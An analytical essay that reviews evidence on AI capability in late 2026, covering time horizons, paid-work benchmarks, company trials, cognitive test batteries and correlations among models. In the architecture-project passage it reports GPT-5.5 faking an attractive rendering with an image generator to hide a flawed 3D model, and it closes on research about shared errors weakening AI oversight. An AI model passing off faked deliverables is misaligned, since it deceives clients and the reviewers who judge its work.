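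This helps to explain why models look much weaker inside companies than on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam estimates 80% horizons of only about nine minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes for work at OpenAI, after adjusting the results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long. If the companies measured tasks by the time their own experienced staff would need, the staff's familiarity with the work could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Messier work might explain the remaining factor of two to eight.

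Models usually start each task with no experience of the project. They can read its files far faster than a person can, but they don't know about last month's failed repair unless someone wrote it down. This lack of unwritten knowledge was one likely reason AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

Models can learn within a single task. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules in fewer moves than most people, as long as the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. It is less clear that models improve from one attempt to the next. The research organization Epoch AI tested learning from experience with EBR-bench in July 2026 and found little sign of it.

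Models' scores on Slay the Spire, by contrast, have risen quickly. In this computer game, the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, and starts again with different cards and enemies after each defeat. People improve mostly by learning from their defeats, but a newer model may play better just because its developer trained it better. To test whether a model learns from its own defeats, a researcher could let one copy keep notes from game to game, make another start fresh each time, and see whether the gap between their scores grows.

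## Real jobs done by AI alone

METR's chart covers mostly software tasks that a program can score. Other researchers have given AI whole pieces of paid work, such as a client report or a set of architectural drawings, and compared the results with what professionals produced. On OpenAI's test, models had caught up with professionals by early 2026, but in the best published result on another test, a model matched the professional on only about one project in six. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of work in each test and what counts as a pass.

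### Three tests of paid work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the US economy. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* explains that experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which would take an expert four to seven hours on average. Other experts did the same tasks, and a third group compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which, spending about an hour on each comparison. At first the human experts won narrowly, though the margin varied a lot between industries. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

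The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests AI on freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one produced by a paid professional. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

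In October 2025, the best system automated 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5 because evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 15.8% figure probably covers the full set, since it corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. Newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, less than much older systems.

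*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, collected from more than 250 experts. The experts submitted finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. A program checks the AI's output against the expert's, often in two stages. In a manufacturing task, for example, it first checks whether the AI's instructions for a cutting machine would cause a collision. If so, the task scores zero, however accurate the rest is.

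The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest. The best result on the hardest tasks was one pass out of 38 (2.6%), which four other combinations achieved. Most combinations scored zero on them, although The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* gives 2.6% as the average. If Sun and colleagues used the agents' own results to decide which tasks were hardest, scores near zero were partly inevitable.

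The newest results on this test use partial credit. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A partial-credit score can be far higher than the share of tasks fully passed. In the original results, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned 65% of the available credit on the easiest tasks but fully passed only 38% of them.

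| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of tasks** | Experts wrote them for OpenAI | Freelancers' projects | Experts' own past projects |
| **Grader** | Other experts, blind | Human evaluators | Mostly a program |
| **Human comparison** | Another expert's attempt | A paid professional's deliverable | The expert's reference output |
| **First result** | People narrowly ahead (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24.0% (June 2026) |
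| **Later result** | Parity (GPT-5.2, by February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) | 5.2-point gain in partial credit from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 points on GDPval v2, its internal successor to GDPval. This gain doesn't show how either model compares with professionals.

### What counts as matching a professional

GDPval and the RLI calculate their scores in similar ways. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests, lists GDPval's measures as the win rate and the win-or-tie rate. If a model wins a share W of its comparisons and ties a share T, then

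win-or-tie rate = W + T

A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45% has a win-or-tie rate of 55%, although it loses more often than it wins. The RLI's automation rate is also a kind of win-or-tie rate, because it counts work that is at least as good as the professional's. The formula therefore can't explain why AI came near parity on one test and failed almost totally on the other, about a month apart.

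GDPval's graders don't know which version is the AI's and can prefer it, whereas the RLI's evaluators treat the professional's deliverable as the gold standard. A second freelancer would not match the first on every RLI project, so the human level on that test is below 100%. If the two were equally skilled and never tied, the second would do better about half the time. A fair human baseline may therefore be closer to 50% than to 100%, but 15.8% is still far below it.

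Disagreement between graders also pulls GDPval scores toward 50%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a criticism from the research firm SemiAnalysis that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of tasks. If a model's work were better on 30% of tasks, but graders chose at random in 40% of comparisons, the model would win 38% of the time (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50%), and the professionals' lead would look smaller than it is.

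### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

GDPval and RLI differ most clearly in the files the AI has to produce. GDPval draws on fields such as finance, law and retail, where the result is often a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many RLI projects involve producing 3D models, architectural plans, video, animation or audio. One project requires a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. A person would do much of this in specialized graphical software, which current AI agents use badly. Epoch AI cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually.

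On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 got round this weakness by using an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the building. Its actual 3D model was flawed, but a client would have to open the model to notice. AI judges tested in place of people on the RLI rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. They ranked the models correctly, but they had the same trouble with professional software as the agents they were judging.

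The Berkeley results suggest that using the software is only part of the difficulty. About a third of the public tasks have graphical software as their main tool, but agents mostly tried to do the work with scripts and typed commands. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in one harness and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of specialist knowledge, and that agents improvised scripts because they did not know how a professional would do the job. They classified the failures of only one model, so others may fail for different reasons.

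GDPval's briefs also make the work easier. SemiAnalysis objects that each prompt supplies every detail the model needs, although finding those details is a large part of most jobs. In November 2026 it released its own test, GDPx, in which a model may have to search about 2,000 files on a company takeover. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar result on AA-Briefcase, which scatters the information across thousands of messages, emails and transcripts. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details they could find only by combining several sources.

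Both tests are also stricter than GDPval and have longer tasks, so the missing context may not account for all of the difference. The missing context probably explains less of the gap between GDPval and the RLI, since RLI projects come with source files too.

Task length could explain a good part of that gap. The average RLI project was worth $600, or 15 hours' work at $40 an hour, which is about three times as long as a typical GDPval task. If an AI model's chance of matching a professional halves with every five hours of work, as in the constant-failure model that Ord uses for time horizons, a model at 50% on five-hour tasks would be at 12.5% on 15-hour ones. That is still well above 2.5%. The hourly rate is also a guess, and Sun and colleagues put both tests in the same category, with tasks that take people hours to days.

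The last difference is in how good the work must be. A GDPval grader picks the better of two versions, even if neither is good enough to send to a client. The RLI's standard is whether a paying client would accept the work. How much this can matter is clear from BankerToolBench, a test built with about 500 current and former investment bankers. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives the bankers' verdicts on the AI's spreadsheets, slides and reports:

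| Verdict | Share of outputs | Pass rate if this is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to send | 0% | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% | 32% |
| Needs a major rework | 41% | 73% |
| Unusable | 27% | |

The pass rate for the same outputs ranges from zero to 73%, depending on the standard. The models were from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones might do better under every standard.

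No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. File types seem to matter most for the RLI, since so many of its projects need software that agents can barely use. GDPval still shows that models can do as well as experienced professionals on well-specified documents in many fields, but those professionals rarely spend their whole day on such documents. One Useful Thing notes that GDPval measures tasks, while a job consists of many tasks and AI may be able to do only some of them.

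### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI, whose work includes testing models and writing reports, gave AI tools three tasks to see how much of that work they could do. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after about 40 comments that the researcher would rather have started again. The last task was copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of the sites but made up the footnotes.

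Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarize a larger trial from October. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and designing research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

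Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They did worse on open-ended tasks that required broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. Models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. The researchers concluded that models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch".

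This pattern may be partly due to how developers train models. They can easily reward a model for code that passes its tests, but it is much harder to judge automatically whether an article is well written or an experiment is worth running. Epoch's February article makes this argument about writing, and adds that developers have more to gain from improving models' coding than their writing, because programmers outnumber writers and earn more.

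Agents may also be bad at noticing that a plan has failed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. The agents' own AI reviews had pointed out many of the same problems that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else, and left more than half of their budget unspent.

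These trials are closer to real work than most tests, but they are small and their graders were not neutral. Epoch's staff set the standard and had an interest in the answer, and the researchers who wrote the two papers knew they were reading AI work and may have preferred their own approach. The models made one attempt at each of 11 tasks, so luck could also have affected their ranking. But the main finding seems fairly robust, since Epoch got the same result with newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its work, and none met its standard for an employee.

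### OpenAI's records of its own research

A drawback of tests is that someone has to choose the tasks. Records of AI use at work avoid this because the tasks came up anyway. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help.

| Work a task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
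| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied a lot between kinds of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved launching it. They succeeded at 25% of tasks on code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

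Yiyou Sun, who led the Berkeley study, told The College Fix that the nature of the work matters more than the industry, because repetitive work produces a lot of data that developers can easily check and use for training. That explanation would fit this pattern, since watching a training run for signs of trouble is more repetitive than writing new code for inference.

OpenAI estimated whether its coding agents had succeeded at each task and how long the task would have taken a person. These estimates come from internal measurements, not from an experiment in which people and agents did the same tasks. OpenAI also had an interest in the results, because it sells these agents and says people remain central to its research. Success can also be hard to judge from a record of the work. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

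The rise from March to October may partly reflect changes in what researchers asked the agents to do. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grew from a quarter of all tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 39% to 53% without any improvement in the agents. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running work, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

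Agents can be worth having even if they fail more than half the time, because a researcher can start several at once and discard the failures, as long as the failures are easy to spot. OpenAI asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff.

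### Do the records contradict the benchmarks?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that records like OpenAI's show AI to be far less capable than benchmarks imply. He starts from the rule of thumb that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with each five-point gain on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the latest models, this gives a horizon of several hours, 33 to 41 times as long as he estimates for work at OpenAI (16 minutes) and Google (nine minutes).

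Naam also argues that the gap is growing. If it stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag the benchmarks by about five doublings, or less than two years at the recent pace. But he finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend.

Whether progress on real work looks slow depends on the success rate. A rough check is to draw a curve of the type METR uses through OpenAI's two figures for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges:

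| Implied task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | about 50 min | about 2 h 10 min |
| At 80% success | about 13 min | about 16 min |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. That would support Naam's view of reliable work but not a general claim that progress inside OpenAI is slow. The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it is based on. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck, especially because he adjusted OpenAI's data first.

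One objection to Naam is that people give agents tasks that are ambiguous, unusually hard or impossible. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests where it can, but nobody screens a researcher's daily requests. Naam's adjustment of OpenAI's data partly accounts for this, and he reports that the adjustment hardly changes his conclusions.

Simple arithmetic supports him on impossible tasks. If a share u of tasks is impossible and agents succeed at a share s of all tasks, their success rate on the possible ones is

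r = s / (1 − u)

The overall success rate is 46%, so even if 20% of the tasks were impossible, the success rate on the rest would be only 57.5%. For that rate to reach 80% on the two-to-four-hour tasks, about 43% of them would have to be impossible, which seems far too many for tasks that professional researchers chose.

The reply is stronger for tasks that are possible but hard. Asking an agent takes a researcher little time, so it can make sense to try something with a one-in-five chance of working. Researchers' familiarity with their own projects also makes the same work look shorter in company records than on METR's chart. These effects could explain much of the difference even if both sets of figures are right.

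Success rates can also overstate the agents' ability, because researchers learn which requests tend to fail and may stop making them. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents were rarely involved in high-level planning, so their success rates mostly leave out the kind of open-ended work on which models did worst in Epoch's trial.

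## Whole profiles compared: AI with people, small models with large ones

When a model fails at a job, the result rarely shows which ability was too weak. To find out, researchers use test batteries that measure many abilities separately, as psychologists do with people. Models score well on knowledge and language in the batteries published so far, but the results for many other abilities differ between batteries. Comparisons between models are more consistent. A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others too, so a small general-purpose model is weaker than a large one at nearly everything.

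### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from different versions of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten, and leave out movement and touch because they want to measure mental rather than physical abilities.

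Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills. For long-term memory storage, a model can earn four points for linking pieces of information, such as a face and a name, three for remembering the gist of a story or film, and three for recalling things exactly. A tester might show the model a draft novel and ask the next day how it ends.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
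|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the battery to people. A score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every area, from calculus to judging music, which many graduates have not. So GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean that it has 57% of a typical person's abilities. The scores also stop at ten, so a model that knows far more than any individual gets no extra credit. Showing a jagged profile requires evidence of both a model's weak spots and its leads over people, and the battery can reveal only the weak spots.

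The total also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strengths offset severe weaknesses. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score zero overall because it scores zero for memory storage. GPT-4 would also score zero overall, so the totals would hide the progress between the two models. If GPT-5 scored one point for memory storage, its total would rise from 57% to 58% by ordinary averaging, but from zero to about 49% by the geometric mean. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem with averaging and recommend reporting the whole profile. Their example is a model that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would still have a kind of amnesia.

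There seem to be no published totals for 2026 models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the 2025 scores in November. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects that GPT-5.4 with an agent harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. This guess is informal but plausible, because a harness can save notes and return them to the model later.

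Whether such notes should count is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness, such as rereading an entire project because it cannot remember working on it. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. A person with severe amnesia may likewise manage much better with a notebook. A psychologist would still record the amnesia, while an employer would care more about how well the notebook works.

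### Eight abilities inferred from old tests

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) worked out which abilities each question in existing benchmarks demands. They compare this to rating a high jumper. Knowing that she can clear two metres helps predict her next jump more than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts at unstated heights.

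Prunty and colleagues collected 19,535 usable questions from 22 benchmarks. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated each question from zero to five on how much it demanded each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others. Six models from Google and OpenAI then answered the questions.

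The last step was to infer each model's abilities from its right and wrong answers. Suppose that a model has level cₖ on ability k and a question demands level Dₖ. The margin is mₖ = cₖ − Dₖ. For a question that needs K abilities, the log-odds of a correct answer are

z = α − log[(1/K) Σ exp(−mₖ)]

where α is a constant shared by all the models. The formula gives the most weight to the smallest margin, so a serious weakness does more harm than a strength can repair. For example, a model with a level of 5.6 for factual memory and 0.3 for keeping track of objects would have margins of 3.6 and −1.7 on a question that demands level two of both. Its odds of success would be about seven times lower than if the two margins simply averaged out.

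These are the average results for the six models:

| Ability | Inferred level | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and concepts) | 5.6 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 65% |
| Language | 4.0 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.2 | 56% |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses of objects) | 1.2 | 57% |
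| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 0.3 | 46% |

The inferred levels differ enormously, but the accuracies in the last column are similar for every ability except object permanence. Nearly every question needs several abilities, so a wrong answer lowers the accuracy for all of them, and the formula determines which one the failure is attributed to. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the formula. Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated models with known abilities, and it recovered the shape of their profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92. But they generated the simulated answers with the same formula, so the test is not evidence that real models fail in this way.

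The eight scales are also not comparable with one another. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a level-four demand is equally hard on every scale, so models might look worse at planning than at language partly because of how the two scales were written. As a next step, they propose giving people the same questions so that researchers can express each score relative to human performance. Until someone does this, the existing results cannot show whether a model is above or below people on any of the eight abilities.

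The comparison between the six models is more reliable because they all answered the same questions. Their profiles had similar shapes but different overall levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 3.7, while the four weakest models averaged between 2.6 and 2.9. The best models stood out mainly in planning and integrating information, and differed much less from the others in knowledge and language. The questions were mostly text and the models had no tools, so the profiles provide little evidence about vision or about agents with a good harness.

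### Abilities that leave few traces

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, try to explain why models have gaps at all. They argue that models learn from what people write and do, which reveals only part of the thinking behind it. A published proof, for instance, rarely records how its author noticed that an earlier approach was failing. They identify six areas in which this missing information matters:

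- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the situation changes
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, or coming up with a new explanation for some evidence
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

In their main example, they asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build a small web application with three chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. None did so reliably in ten attempts, most often because the positions were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was in check. When they gave Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept using the same approach, even though it had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A beginner might have struggled to write the program but would probably have tried out the puzzles.

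This is good evidence of poor self-monitoring in one case, but the evidence for the wider explanation is weaker. Mineault and colleagues classified 37 benchmarks that developers had reported for three leading models, and found that few tested the abilities on their list. This shows that developers rarely report measuring these abilities, not that models lack them. They also cite the ARC puzzles as an example of people adapting quickly while models struggle, but the best models had passed the average human tester on ARC-AGI-2 well before the paper appeared in August 2026.

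Mineault and colleagues also compare people with models on METR's tasks. The human testers' 80% time horizon was only about 4% of their 50% horizon, compared with about 20% for recent models. They interpret this as a sign that people recover from mistakes better, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. But Claude Mythos Preview had much longer horizons than the testers, at least 16 hours for 50% success and about three hours for 80%. The testers' 50% horizon was about 90 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about four minutes. If success rates kept falling along the same curves, people would overtake the model only on tasks of about 230 hours, where both would succeed about 1% of the time. The testers were new to each task, so these results do not show that the model would beat people who know the project.

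### Do human tests measure the same thing in a model?

The three accounts use similar names for abilities but often reach different conclusions about them.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues (GPT-5) | Prunty and colleagues | Mineault and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | Full marks for inferring what others know | Among the three strongest | Missing |
| Planning | Full marks | Among the three weakest | Partial progress |
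| Common sense | Full marks | No separate score | Missing |
| Learning over time | Zero | Not tested | Missing |

Some of this is due to differences in models and definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues give a typical planning problem as fitting three cities and their flight connections into a 14-day trip, while Prunty and colleagues combine planning with imagining the effects of actions. In people, such differences would matter less, because someone who does well on one test of an ability usually does well on others. Psychologists rely on this when they use a short test to judge a broad ability.

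Nobody has established that the same shortcut works for models. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general, but a model can copy a list from its prompt and still lose track of a delivery in a simulated business, as models did in Vending-Bench. Prunty and colleagues add that human tests are short and often appear in training data. A model may pass a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because it has seen many similar stories, then fail in an unfamiliar situation.

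Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this by defining tasks instead of relying on a fixed set of questions, and they suggest rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorized the answers. This helps with memorization, but it remains unclear how much we can infer from a pass. Even GPT-4 got full marks for common sense, based on questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Three years later, 42 of 53 models still advised someone who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

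Annotating questions, as Prunty and colleagues do, has a related weakness. The ratings describe what a question would demand of a person, but a model may answer it differently. Their example is programming, which takes a lot of planning for people but which models may do largely by matching patterns. They conclude that only results from real use can show where descriptions based on people are misleading.

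Psychologists developed the human theory long before anyone used it to judge AI, so they could not have chosen its categories to favour a particular verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this defence does not cover later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and decide what counts as a pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own cognitive taxonomy, so even the list of abilities is not settled.

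Morris and colleagues consider three kinds of list for measuring jaggedness. A list of cognitive abilities is manageable, with only about ten to twenty categories, but it may leave out things that models can do and people cannot. A list of practical skills, such as writing and coding, is easier to interpret, but one standard catalogue has about 14,000 of them. A list based on how people actually use AI would suit policymakers, but it would keep changing with the economy.

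The choice of tests affects the jaggedness index, which measures the spread of a model's scores relative to people. A model that is two standard deviations above the human mean in mathematics and one below it in visual puzzles has an index of 1.5. If a researcher adds two more mathematics tests with the same result, the index falls to 1.3, although the model is no less uneven than before.

The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the example with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline from a broader group. If both baselines came from ordinary adults, the model's lead in mathematics would almost certainly be larger. If that lead reached the cap of three standard deviations, the index would rise from 1.5 to 2.0. The index is useful for tracking a model over time when the tests and the human group stay the same, but a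 single value means little.

For now, the test batteries are more useful for identifying possible gaps between models and people than for measuring the size of those gaps. The gap in long-term learning is the most convincing, because it appears in two of the three accounts and is consistent with models' weak results on learning from experience in Epoch AI's EBR-bench.

### One main dimension among models

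For comparing models with each other, researchers can treat benchmarks as a set of exams and look for patterns in the scores. They first convert each model's score on benchmark j into standard deviations from the average model, zⱼ. Principal component analysis then finds the weights vⱼ for which the sum

G = Σ vⱼ zⱼ

captures as much as possible of the differences between models. The squares of the weights add up to one. If every benchmark put the models in the same order with the same spacing, G would capture all of the differences. If the benchmarks had nothing in common, it would capture little more than one benchmark does.

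In practice, G captures most of the variation in test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to five well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and found that G accounted for 90% of the variance. Two other 2026 analyses, *One Capability or Many?* and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a dominant dimension, using different sets of tests.

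| Analysis | Data | Share explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Recent frontier models | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Typical tests of people, according to Krakauer | | 40% to 60% |

Ruan and colleagues' *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three dimensions explained about 97% of the differences between models' benchmark scores. The first was a general capability to which every benchmark contributed. Within each family of models, each tenfold increase in training computation raised this capability by about the same amount. A smaller model in the same family should therefore tend to score lower on every benchmark.

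It is unfair to conclude from these figures that models are more one-dimensional than people. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which raises the correlations. A psychologist who tested toddlers and adults together would also find one huge dimension. Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks that span many years. The 79% figure is less affected by this problem, because *One Capability or Many?* used frontier models from a single point in time.

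Krakauer also reports that the share explained by G fell from 92% to 64% after developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. He interprets this as growing specialization, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and he acknowledges that four are too few to confirm a second dimension.

Other analyses do find smaller dimensions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one, named after Anthropic's Claude, that is barely distinguishable from chance. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and mathematics. The number of dimensions also depends on the tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses six for MTEB, a collection of tests for models that turn text into numerical representations.

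Even with one dominant dimension, models often rank differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, and 0.79 between those from the same category. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that when one of two randomly chosen models does better on one benchmark, it also does better on the other about three times in four. If the two models are two standard deviations apart on the first benchmark, this rises to about 92%.

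These analyses also do not include people, so they cannot show that a person's abilities would lie along the same line. The clock-reading results suggest they would not, since people read far more clocks correctly than models that could outperform most people at mathematics.

### When smaller models do better

On a few tasks, larger models have done worse because they were better at learning from their training data. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning entries from a 2022 contest that offered prizes for finding such tasks. One task asks the model to write a famous saying with a different last word. Larger models know the saying better and more often end it with the usual word. Another task redefines a familiar mathematical symbol and asks a question about it, and larger models are more likely to use the ordinary meaning.

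The effect does not always last as models grow. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested larger models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, and performance kept getting worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others it fell at first and then recovered, so medium-sized models did worst. The prize tasks came from a search for exceptions, just as the business case was designed to mislead GPT-4, so they do not show how common such tasks are. All of these models are now old, and newer ones might not make the same mistakes.

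Small specialized models provide clearer exceptions. The small system that won the 2025 ARC competition scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than OpenAI's much larger o3 had that spring. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a network with only seven million parameters that scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That was higher than the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model at the time, but the small network could only solve the kinds of puzzle it was trained on.

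Such models are poor examples of general weakness, because they are very good in one area and useless elsewhere. That advantage may not last, and general models have since passed both of these small systems by a wide margin. But an experimenter who chooses a specialized model as a labeler would be testing a very different kind of overseer from a small general model.

### When models make the same mistakes

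A small model that scores lower than a large one on every benchmark may still correctly answer some questions that the large model gets wrong. How useful this is depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) studied this overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. The researchers therefore compare their agreement with what chance would produce. In a simplified version, suppose that two models answer shares p₁ and p₂ of the questions correctly and that each question has n options. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree at a rate of

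e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to choose the same wrong answer. If they actually agree at a rate of a, their similarity is

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

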